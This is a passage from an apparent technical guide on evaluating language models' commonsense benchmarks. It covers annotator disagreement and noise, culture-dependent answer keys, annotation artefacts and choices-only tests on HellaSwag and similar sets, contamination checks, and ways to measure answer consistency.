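System noise is the square root of the sum of the squared level noise, the squared pattern noise and the residual. For TG-CSR's multiple-choice questions about a holiday abroad, level noise was 0.035, pattern noise 0.224 and the residual 0.063. The sum is 0.001 + 0.050 + 0.063 = 0.114, so the system noise is 0.338.

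Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that pattern noise dominates and that the residual is small, but they compare the residual, a squared quantity, with standard deviations. In the same units, the residual is the largest part in this example. The book, however, counts the residual as pattern noise. Level noise matters little whether or not the residual is counted separately, making up less than 4% of the squared system noise in seven of the eight TG-CSR datasets and about a fifth in the other.

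People disagree mainly about particular questions, not because some are stricter overall, so dropping unusual labellers won't remove that kind of disagreement. On ComVE, leaving out workers who had labelled few sentences reduced level noise (differences in overall strictness) but hardly changed pattern noise (differences in how people judge particular sentences) or system noise (the total).

Kejriwal and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each of three groups, sorted by how the five workers had voted. They scored it against both the workers' majority and the key published with ComVE:

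| Vote | Sentences in group | Accuracy against majority | Accuracy against published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| 4–1 | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| 3–2 | 254 | 70% | 76% |

Changing the key moved ChatGPT's score by four points in one group and six in another, in opposite directions. Its overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is 90.6% against the majority answer and 90.4% against the published key, although the two keys differ on which answers were mistakes. Some of the split votes may also come from the method, since ComVE's sentences were meant to be compared in pairs and the workers saw each one alone.

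The audit also scored each labeller as if they were a model, against the majority answer of the other labellers. It reports that disagreement can shift these scores by almost 10 points in some cases. That figure probably overstates the effect, because it reflects the width of the confidence interval around each person's score. At 90% accuracy on 300 questions, sampling error alone makes that interval about 7 points wide.

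### Common sense as agreement with other people

If many everyday questions have no single right answer, a test can instead measure how well a person's views match other people's. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts proposed such a test in 2024. They collected 4,407 statements from sources such as news stories, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and ConceptNet. They recruited 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, through Amazon's crowd-work site. Each person read 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

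Whiting and Watts score both statements and people. A statement's consensus is 2 × |*d* − 0.5|, where *d* is the share of people who agree with it. This is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. The statement's awareness is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view. Its "commonsensicality" is the geometric mean of the two, √(consensus × awareness). For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected others to agree. Consensus is 0.73, awareness is 0.95, and commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83.

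A person's score has the same form:

*M* = √(*C* × *A*)

*C* is the share of statements on which the person agreed with the majority, and *A* is the share on which they correctly predicted the majority's view. The median person scored 79.4%.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same two questions to 35 models. They compared each model with each person on the 50 statements which that person had rated. The best model scored higher than 64.5% of the people, and 25 of the 35 scored below the median person. Some of the scores were:

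| Model | Parameters | Own view matches majority (*C*) | Predicts majority (*A*) | Score (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 billion | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | undisclosed | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | undisclosed | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |

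Small open models such as Mistral-7B matched or beat much larger commercial ones. Within a family of models, larger ones still scored higher, by about 8.6 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

These results don't show that GPT-5 has less common sense than a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 ranked 11th of the 35 models at predicting the majority's view but 25th at sharing it. A model that rejects an aphorism while correctly predicting that most people accept it has made no factual mistake. The score also turns the majority's view into a single answer key. Of 21 people, 12 agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". A model that disagrees, as Claude 3 Opus did, loses as much as it would for denying that a grain of sand is small.

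### Is a model one respondent?

Nguyen and colleagues raise several objections to treating a model as one person in a survey, and they test two of them. The first is that people's own votes help form the majority they are scored against, which gives them an advantage over the models. When each model's vote counted too, scores rose by one or two points and the ranking barely changed. The second is that a model might give the answer the user seems to want instead of its own. They prompted three GPT models to answer as independent survey participants, and concluded that the models had probably been doing so already.

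Other objections are harder to answer. Unlike a person, who holds one view of a statement, a model gives probabilities to both "yes" and "no". The method counts a 51% "yes" and a 99% "yes" as the same vote. It also ignores any other reply, so if a model mostly declines to comment on a political slogan, its recorded view comes from the small remaining probability.

A model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so one could also treat it as a whole population. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by counting a 90% probability of "yes" as 90 people out of 100 agreeing. They then compared each statement's commonsensicality in the simulated population with that among real people. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43 and GPT-4o reached 0.13, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. Many models put nearly all their probability on one answer, so their simulated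 populations were far more unanimous than people are.

The raters were 44 years old on average and mostly had college degrees. Nguyen and colleagues say a model's rank might change if the comparison group were American students. The test's statements include many aphorisms and political claims, on which people differ more than on plain facts. Almost all the models scored higher when the test used only factual statements or statements about the physical world.

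### Grading answers instead of marking them right or wrong

If options are rated on a plausibility scale, an evaluator can separate an answer that is slightly less likely than the best one from an absurd answer, which a single gold answer doesn't allow. TG-CSR's labellers rated each option as a very good fit, a good fit, not sure or a bad fit. Palta and colleagues used a five-point scale, and in 22.4% of questions the highest-rated option was not the gold answer.

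*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write test sentences for psychologists who study how people understand events. It isn't a benchmark for models, but it shows where people's judgments diverge. Starting from a verb, the system writes four sentences that differ only in who performs the action and are meant to be clearly plausible, somewhat plausible, somewhat implausible and clearly implausible. For "catch", the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on the soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina, in that order.

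Eight psycholinguistics students each rated the same 120 of these sentences on a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible). The average ratings for the four levels were in the intended order: 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. The students disagreed most about the "somewhat implausible" sentences, such as the one about the hockey player.

Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic similar to alpha, averaged 0.53 between two students when any difference in level counted as full disagreement. It rose to 0.81 when smaller differences counted for less, so most of the disagreement was between neighbouring levels. If commonsense benchmarks behave similarly, scoring against a single gold answer counts many small differences of degree as errors.

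Baghel and colleagues also had models rate the sentences. GPT-5.1 agreed with the students as well as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.53. But the best model classified only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences correctly, so models can't yet replace human raters on the cases where human judgment matters most.

### Questions whose answers depend on where people live

People disagree partly because they live in different places, and a vote within one country can hide this. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) studied the problem in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, using 200 questions from CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked questions whose gold answers she expected Ghanaians to reject. Volunteers in Ghana and the United States then wrote new answers, rated them from 1 to 5 and voted on the finished questions. When asked where to save coins, Ghanaians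 favoured a susu box and Americans a piggy bank. Each group largely agreed within itself, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 among the Ghanaians and 0.86 among the Americans.

The final set has 175 questions, each with a Ghanaian answer, an American answer and a distractor from each country. When the question mentioned neither country, Llama 3 70B chose the American answer 68.6% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23.4%. When it was given the four options without the question, it chose the two about equally often (41.6% and 41.8%). The wording of the American options alone therefore doesn't explain the preference. Acquaye and colleagues chose the questions because they expected disagreement, so the study can't show what share of the original benchmarks has this problem.

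*Global PIQA* approaches the same problem by having native speakers write the questions. One part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and 59.9% of them refer to something local, such as a dish, a holiday or a custom. A second part has 103 questions without local references, translated into 131 varieties. On the translated questions, the open model Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages.

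Comparing scores on the translated and locally written questions helps separate weak language skills from weak local knowledge. In Lingala, spoken in central Africa, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. Guessing should have made the local score higher, because the local questions have two options and the translated ones have four. But the local questions vary in difficulty from language to language, and with about 100 questions in each part, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

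Even questions without local references can become unanswerable when translated. *Global PIQA* dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the languages use the same verb for both.

Common sense can also vary within a country. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs and recorded an answer for a region when at least four of them agreed. All five regions had a recorded answer for 132 questions, but they shared the same answer on only 52 (39.4%). With five people per region, chance often decides whether an answer is recorded. If 70% of a region shares a custom, at least four of the five people will name it only about half the time.

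An answer key labelled in the United States measures how closely a model's answers match American ones, even if the model is used elsewhere. Random mistakes in a key lower the scores of all good models about equally, but an American key consistently favours a model that suggests a piggy bank to a user in Accra over one that suggests a susu box. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will serve Ghanaian users needs Ghanaian answers, at least for questions about customs, food, money and family. Questions about whether a trophy fits in a suitcase should need less adjustment.

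### Dropping contested questions, scoring them or both

An evaluator who wants a failure rate on clear questions should drop the contested ones, but the result depends on the voting rule. Requiring all five of five voters to agree discards 23% of the questions on which 95% of the population agrees and keeps 17% of those on which only 70% agree. Requiring at least 18 of 20 to agree lowers these figures to about 8% and 4%. At a minute per vote, collecting 20 votes on each of CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions would take about 400 hours. Collecting them only for the roughly 300 questions that at least one model missed would take 100 hours.

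ComVE would lose 38% of its sentences if the evaluator kept only those that people judged unanimously, and the rest would be easier. The evaluator would also learn nothing about how a model handles disagreement, which matters for an assistant that gives advice on manners or family life.

The alternative is to score the model against the spread of human answers. Suppose that 20 people choose among three options and 11 pick "proud", 7 "relieved" and 2 "accomplished" (the votes are invented). The shares are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Model A gives the options probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and model B gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Both would answer "proud", so accuracy can't separate them. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, can:

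- Model A: (0.40 + 0.31 + 0.09)/2 = 0.40
- Model B: (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/2 = 0.05

Twenty people are a small sample of the population, so even a perfect model wouldn't get a distance of zero. The evaluator should measure the distance between two random halves of the people, as Nguyen and colleagues did with correlations, and use it as the baseline. A model's probabilities may reflect its own uncertainty instead of a forecast of how people differ, so the prompt should ask what share of people would choose each option.

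Reporting both results is usually best, because the failure rate on clear questions shows how often the model gets easy things wrong, while the distance on contested ones shows whether it treats one group's habits as everyone's. The evaluator should choose the voting rule before seeing any model's answers, since otherwise it is easy to label the questions a favoured model missed as contested.

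## Checking for shortcuts and annotation artefacts

An annotation artefact is a pattern, left by the way people or programs made a dataset, that can let a model match the gold answer without the reasoning the question calls for. For example, if the right option is usually the longest, or the only one in good English, a model that tends to pick long or well-written options will score well. Artefacts usually make a model look better than it is, whereas a faulty answer key makes a good model look worse. The higher scores can hide the failures that an evaluator of reliability wants to find.

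### The habits of a few question writers

When a few people write most of a dataset, their habits become part of it. One writer might tend to make the right option the most specific, and another might reuse a phrase whenever the answer is a place. A model trained on a writer's questions can learn these habits and use them to answer that writer's questions in the test set.

CommonsenseQA is vulnerable to shortcuts based on writers' styles, because ten of its 122 question writers produced more than 85% of the questions. Talmor and colleagues told the writers to avoid words closely tied to the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door". This removes an obvious clue but not the patterns in each writer's style.

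Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT-base to guess who had written each question. For CommonsenseQA's five most productive writers, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. F1 combines the share of a writer's questions that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, where 1 is a perfect score. The writers' styles are therefore easy to recognise, but a model can use style to find the answer only if the style differs between right and wrong options.

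Geva and colleagues tested whether a model is more accurate when told who wrote each question. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). On OpenbookQA, accuracy rose by a statistically significant 4.2 points.

"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" tested a model on questions by writers whose work it had not been trained on. For each of five groups of five minor CommonsenseQA writers, it compared accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. The differences were −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 and +6.5 points, an average drop of about one point. Each group had only about 45 to 100 questions, and repeated runs varied by 7 to 11 points, so these results can't establish whether accuracy falls on unseen writers. On OpenbookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points.

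A further experiment gives better evidence of annotator effects in CommonsenseQA. For each of five prolific question writers, Geva and colleagues held out all the writer's questions, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training data. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in every case. If those questions had just been hard, a few examples from the same person would not have helped so much.

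Bias from question writers' habits matters most for models trained on a benchmark's own training questions, as nearly all models were before 2020. A model that answers from a prompt can pick up these habits only from solved examples in the prompt or from benchmark questions in its training text. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test questions. They got the writers' identities from the dataset's creators. An evaluator without that information can write the solved examples instead.

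### Answering without the question

HellaSwag's artefacts come mainly from the early GPT model that generated its wrong endings. Adversarial filtering removed the wrong endings that BERT could detect in 2019, but it does not prevent a stronger model from detecting those that remain. In one remaining wrong ending, the advice is to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

Evaluators usually look for giveaways in the answer options with a choices-only test, which removes the question and shows the model only the options. If nothing in the options points to the answer, the model should score at chance. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test on four open models with HellaSwag and two sets of exam questions, ARC (school science) and MMLU (mostly college subjects). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model clearly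 beat a program that always picks the most common answer position. LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

A model can score well without seeing the question for more than one reason. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the options soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model may take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it may reason that the other three are hard to recycle, guess that the missing question is about recycling, and answer that. Both lead to the same choice, so automatic marking doesn't distinguish them.

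In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by changing the prompt. To test for memorisation first, they kept the question but put the gold answer in all four positions, left the options blank, or removed them, then asked for the letter of the right option. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do this, and the models barely beat the baseline in one case. The test would miss a model that had memorised the answer's wording but not its letter.

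Next they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than with all the options together, so part of their success came from comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one ending at a time, which suggests that the endings themselves contain clues to who or what wrote them.

In the final test, the models had to write the missing question and then answer it. In a sample of 50 ARC items where LLaMA-2 reached the correct answer this way, 43 of the invented questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of these matched the original question in meaning. In 50 items where LLaMA-2 reached a wrong answer, none of the invented questions matched the original.

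Newer models are better at answering from the choices alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. They also read 180 pieces of reasoning that three of the models wrote while answering without the question. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. Other reasoning recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and picked the gold answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it picked a wrong answer.

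The same paper shows how to repair an item. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question because the other three belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer chose the correct answer.

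A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked that the reasoning fitted the chosen answers and mentioned clues they had planted, but still treat it as soft evidence. This evidence suggests that a high choices-only score is a reason to read the questions but doesn't prove they are faulty.

PIQA shows a third possibility: applying common sense to the options alone. In its question about making an outdoor pillow, a reader who has never seen the goal can reject the tin can because nobody can inflate one.

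Even if a model succeeds without the question by legitimately inferring it from the answer options, that success is of limited use for measuring reliability. A person who asks a chatbot for advice doesn't supply four possible answers. If a model can answer an item with or without the question, the item provides little evidence about whether the model reads what users write.

### HellaSwag under inspection

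Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions for faults:

| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is garbled or makes no sense on its own | 85.1% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the gold ending | 24.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| A wrong ending is the best one | 1.1% |

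Edwin Chen had earlier given a much lower estimate, reporting in a 2023 blog post that 36% of a sample of 300 questions contained errors.

The 85.1% figure depends heavily on who is judging. Two people checked 100 of the questions and agreed on whether a wrong ending was implausible in only 40 cases, fewer than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.24). The published agreement figures are consistent with one reader marking about 90 of the 100 questions as having an implausible wrong ending and the other marking about 30. Gemini was close to the first, stricter reader. The 8.0% figure is no more reliable, because the two people and Gemini hardly ever named the same extra correct endings. In the *BenchMarker* audit, the same Gemini model, given a different prompt, judged that 18% of the questions had more than one correct answer.

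The faults affect scores in the expected direction. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% overall and 64% on questions with an implausible wrong ending. Since those questions make up 85.1% of the set, it must have scored about 50% on the others.

Chizhov and colleagues found stronger evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the endings. They ran ten models with the full question and again without it, and on average about 68% of the predictions stayed the same. Replacing the question with meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") gave similar results. A model that picked at random without the question would repeat its earlier answer a quarter of the time. After correcting for these chance matches, the question made no difference to about 57% of the answers ((0.68 − 0.25)/0.75).

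When the question was withheld, all ten models chose the gold ending on 18% of the items. Ten random guessers would all do so on about one item in a million. At least one of the ten models was right on 75% of the items, but this is not evidence of a shortcut, since at least one of ten random guessers would be right on 94%.

Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination isn't the main cause, because many of the unchanged predictions were wrong. Of every 100 predictions by Llama 3.2 1B, 69 stayed the same, and 26 of those 69 were wrong. A model that had memorised the answer key would repeat right answers, not wrong ones. This argument is convincing for the wrong answers, but the model may still have memorised some of the right ones.

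### Other benchmarks without their questions

Chizhov and colleagues turned their checks into a software package called BenCheck and ran it on three more benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model:

| Benchmark | Chance | Full question | Question removed | Filler text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 52.3% |
| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
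| Global PIQA (English) | 50% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 49.0% |

PIQA appears to be about as affected as HellaSwag. Its score drops less partly because chance is higher. By the guessing formula from the first section, Gemma could answer 72% of HellaSwag with the question and 53% without it, and the same figures for PIQA are 73% and 54%. Global PIQA's writers took more care over language, and BenCheck found far fewer grammar errors in its wrong answers (15% against 34%), but its English part is just as easy to answer without the goal. That part has only 100 questions, so its scores could be off by about 8 points either way.

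WinoGrande is the exception, because Gemma's score falls to chance when it sees only the two names and not the sentence. This is weak evidence against shortcuts. Gemma scored only 58.9% with the sentence in this set-up, so its score had little room to fall. WinoGrande's twin sentences are a better argument for the benchmark. They are nearly identical but have opposite answers, so preferring one name doesn't help, although filtering broke up many of the pairs.

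CommonsenseQA has a similar protection, because each set of three questions shares three concepts, and each concept is the correct answer to one question. A program that always prefers "bridge" to "waterfall" and "valley" gets one of the three questions right. The BenchMarker results fit this. Balepur and colleagues gave three flagship models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) the answer options without the questions and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84% of HellaSwag, 88% of PIQA and 52% of Social IQa, but only 14% of CommonsenseQA, which is no better than guessing.

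They then asked the models to guess the missing question and had another model compare the guess with the original. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the vote was right and the guess was wrong. That left 14% of HellaSwag, 20% of PIQA, 23% of Social IQa and 4% of CommonsenseQA. The HellaSwag figure seems too low, because the endings often reveal the scene, so a model can easily guess the context and still choose between the endings by their style.

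### Nineteen rules for writing questions

BenchMarker makes three checks on each question:

- It searches the web for the question and its gold answer, as a sign of contamination.
- It looks for shortcuts with the choices-only method just described.
- It tests the writing against 19 rules that teachers use for exams. Among other things, a question should have one best answer, plausible wrong ones and no vague words such as "often".

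Language models do the judging, and their agreement with people is moderate:

| Check | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 71% | 0.44 |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing rules | 82% | 0.53 |

Since 74% of the human labels for writing were "no flaw", a judge that always gave that answer would have agreed with them 74% of the time.

Exam writers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of their rules for writing questions. By that standard, 92% of the sampled questions from PIQA, 95% from Social IQa, 96% from CommonsenseQA and all of those from HellaSwag were unacceptable. Some of the rules matter little here. For example, one forbids asking the reader to complete a sentence, which HellaSwag does by design.

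Still, the flagged questions were harder. Ten models averaged 0.77 on CommonsenseQA questions with two or more writing flaws and 0.89 on the rest. On Social IQa the averages were 0.79 and 0.97. Only about 40 of the 1,000 CommonsenseQA questions had fewer than two flaws, so the 12-point gap there could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18 points. These gaps do not show that bad writing caused the errors, because simple questions are easier both to write well and to answer.

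Removing questions with two or more flaws also changed which model ranked first. Across all 12 benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5 ranked first, Claude 4.5 Sonnet second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third. On the remaining questions, Gemini ranked first, GPT-5 second and Claude fourth. Scoring the models on random samples of the same size changed the ranking less.

Two things weaken this result for commonsense testing. Only about 170 of the remaining questions came from CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa, and none from HellaSwag, so the new ranking depends mostly on exam questions. The models used as judges were also being compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged seven of the 19 rules and GPT-5 judged four. A model may be more likely to call a question unclear when it can't answer it, and removing such questions would favour that model. An evaluator who uses a model to clean a benchmark should choose one that isn't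 in the comparison.

### Repairs that bring other faults

Chizhov and colleagues published GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, in 2025. BenchMarker reports that the filter worked as intended. The share of questions with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, and average accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.84. But the share with endings that don't fit the sentence grammatically rose from 68% to 79%.

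Filtering can't add errors to questions, so the increase must come from the questions that were kept. Chizhov and colleagues point out that strict filtering removes most of HellaSwag's video captions and leaves mainly WikiHow tutorials. In their check, 75.2% of the WikiHow questions had errors in the wrong endings, compared with 54.6% of the caption questions. The change in mix probably explains much of the rise, and it also leaves GoldenSwag covering a narrower range of everyday life.

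Rewriting benchmark items is riskier than filtering them because it can introduce new errors. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, researchers had language models write extra wrong answers. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the gold answer is "zero". A model added "does not change" as a wrong answer, although it is also correct. BenchMarker flagged 10% of MMLU questions and 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having more than one correct answer.

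Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to fix the flaws that BenchMarker had found in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

### Contamination

A model that has seen the test questions in training can answer from memory. Its answers will then look reliable because they will be right and the same on each run, and the model may be very confident in them.

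Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and fails on a share *f* of the others. Its measured failure rate is then (1 − *c*)*f*. If it has memorised half the questions and fails on 4% of the rest, its measured failure rate is 2%. Contamination can thus halve the failure rate, the number that matters most for evaluating reliability, while raising accuracy only from 96% to 98%, a change that is easy to overlook.

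There are several ways to look for it:

- **Search the web for the questions.** This is BenchMarker's method, and it works for any model. It flagged 47% of TruthfulQA, 6% of CommonsenseQA, 5% of PIQA and almost none of HellaSwag or Social IQa.
- **Search the training text.** Software can find exact copies of a question in the few training collections that are open to the public, but it misses reworded copies and can't examine closed models.
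- **Ask for the answer without the means to work it out.** The 2024 prompts with blank or identical options do this, although they detect only memorised letters.
- **Compare with new questions.** A model that does much better on the public questions than on new ones of the same kind has probably seen the public ones.

If a web search finds few of a benchmark's questions online, that is only weak evidence that models haven't seen them. Among the questions that people had also checked, BenchMarker's search found only about 56% of those that were online, though the questions it flagged usually were. Search engines also mainly find web pages, so they may miss the validation sets of the commonsense benchmarks, which anyone can download as data files. Exam questions turn up more often because study sites and flashcards copy them.

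Older benchmarks are more likely to appear in training data. CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were released in 2018 and 2019, so every current model has learned from text collected since then, and papers, tutorials and code examples have quoted their questions for years. HellaSwag is also vulnerable because its gold endings are real text. Training data that includes WikiHow may contain a gold ending in its original article, while the wrong endings exist only in the benchmark. Searching the training data for the complete question wouldn't reveal this.

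The audit found almost no hits for HellaSwag and many for the newer TruthfulQA, so it did not show that older benchmarks were more contaminated. Models also did not score higher on the CommonsenseQA questions it found online. They averaged 0.74 on those and 0.78 on the others, a difference within the margin of error. On MMLU, where 45% of the questions were online, they averaged 0.85 on those and 0.75 on the others. The evidence for contamination of the commonsense benchmarks is therefore mostly circumstantial, but the methods for detecting contamination are too weak to rule it out.

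Writing new questions is the most convincing test, and a modest number is enough to detect a large effect. If a model scores 95% on the public questions and 85% on 100 new ones, the margin of error on the second score is about 7 points, so the drop is probably real. A three-point drop could easily be due to chance. The new questions should go through the same checks as the old ones, since a drop could also mean that they are harder or less clear.

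### Can a flawed test still rank models?

Chizhov and colleagues concede that HellaSwag may still give developers a useful signal, because models that score higher on it tend to be more capable. Their own results make it possible to test this. The table shows accuracy by log-likelihood scoring with the question and without it:

| Model | With question | Without question |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 87% | 65% |
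| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% |
| Granite 3.1 1B | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% |
| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B (distilled) | 42% | 32% |
| PleIAs 1B | 41% | 34% |

The larger and newer models score higher, as they should. HellaSwag can give a team some indication of whether its latest small model has improved.

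However, the ranking hardly depends on the questions. The ten models form 45 pairs, and the two columns put 43 of them in the same order, with one tie and one reversal. The test may therefore mostly rank models by their ability to recognise well-formed text. Models that are better at this usually have more common sense too, which is why the ranking looks right.

It is also less dependable for models with similar scores. Qwen 2.5 32B trails OLMo 2 32B by three points in the table but beat it by six when the prompt included all the endings and the models replied with a number. The top three models in the BenchMarker ranking are just as close, and their order changed when the question set changed.

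A ranking can't replace a failure rate, and artefacts distort failure rates considerably. When Qwen 2.5 32B saw all the endings, it failed on 8% of HellaSwag. It could answer 70% of the items from the endings alone, without the question. It failed on about 17% of the other items even when given the question. Some of the difference arises because these items are harder in other ways, and some of them are faulty. But 17% is probably closer than 8% to the rate at which the model misjudges what happens next in a described scene.

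### A checklist

1. Find out who wrote the questions, who or what wrote the wrong options, and which models helped to filter them.
2. Write the solved examples for the prompt yourself, so that they don't share an author with the test questions.
3. Run each model on the options alone, with the same scoring method as in the main test, and compare the result with chance.
4. If a model scores well above chance, read 100 of the items that it got right without the question. Separate those with a visible giveaway, such as bad grammar or an odd one out, from those where common sense or a good guess at the question would be enough.
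5. Report each model's failure rate on the items it could not answer without the question, next to its overall failure rate.
6. Have two people check a random sample for writing faults, and publish how often they agreed. If a model does the checking, use one that isn't in the comparison.
7. Repeat these checks on any repaired version of a benchmark before relying on it.
8. Search the web for a sample of the questions, and write at least 100 new ones if the result will support a claim about rare failures.
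9. State whether the scores are good enough to rank the models, to estimate how often they fail, or both.

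## Measuring consistency

Even a benchmark with a correct answer key and no questions that give away their answers records only one answer to one version of each question. Users word questions differently, list the choices in different orders and sometimes ask the same question twice. An evaluator can check whether a model's answers are consistent by changing the questions in controlled ways and comparing the answers.

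A model's answer should stay the same when a question is repeated, translated or given with its options in a different order. For example, it should still choose "bridge" as the best place on a river to see water falling without getting wet. Other changes should alter the answer. In the Winograd schema about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, replacing "large" with "small" means that "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

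An evaluator needs to change the question itself as well as rerun it and reorder its options. A program that always picks the longest option gives the same answer every time if only the run and the order vary, so it would look perfectly consistent on those tests alone.

| Change | What the answer should do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Stay the same | Share of questions with the same answer on every run |
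| Reorder the options | Stay the same | Highest minus lowest accuracy as the gold answer moves through the positions |
| Reword or translate | Stay the same | Share of unchanged answers |
| Swap in a Winograd twin, or negate the question | Change | Share of pairs with both members right |
| Replace the right option with "none of the above" | Change | Share of formerly right answers that move to the new option |

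Chance affects consistency scores as it does accuracy scores. A model that guesses at random repeats its answer 20% of the time with five options and 50% of the time with two.

### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the options in one order and 90 with the order reversed. The number it answers correctly in both orders could be anywhere from 80, if it misses ten different questions each time, to 90, if it misses the same ten. In general, a model with accuracies *a* and *b* on two versions of a test is right on both versions for at least *a* + *b* − 1 of the questions and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Finding where the model falls in that range requires a record of each answer, because the two accuracies are the same in every case.

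With more runs, models with the same average accuracy can differ more in how many questions they get right every time. Over five runs of a 100-question benchmark, a model that averages 90% gets 90 questions right on all five if it always misses the same ten, but only about 59 if its misses fall at random (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Most models fall between these two. A model that always gets 80 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20 also averages 90%, and it gets about 81 right on all five runs.

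Five runs can miss occasional failures. If a model fails a question one time in ten, it will answer correctly in all five runs 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same arithmetic can also use published totals to set limits on how many questions a model answered inconsistently. In the trick-question test described earlier, whose totals imply three runs per question, Tang counted 223 correct answers out of 300 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right every time on 58 of the 100 questions. Those 58 questions account for 174 of the correct answers. The other 49 came from questions that Haiku also got wrong at least once. Each of those questions can supply at most two correct answers, so Haiku gave both right and wrong answers to at least 25 questions. The number for GPT-5.4 is between 12 and 23, so Haiku was less consistent.

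### Asking one question many times

In early 2026, a question that many chatbots got wrong spread online: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many AI models. Each model answered once and then ten more times, choosing "walk" or "drive" and giving a reason.

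| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 |
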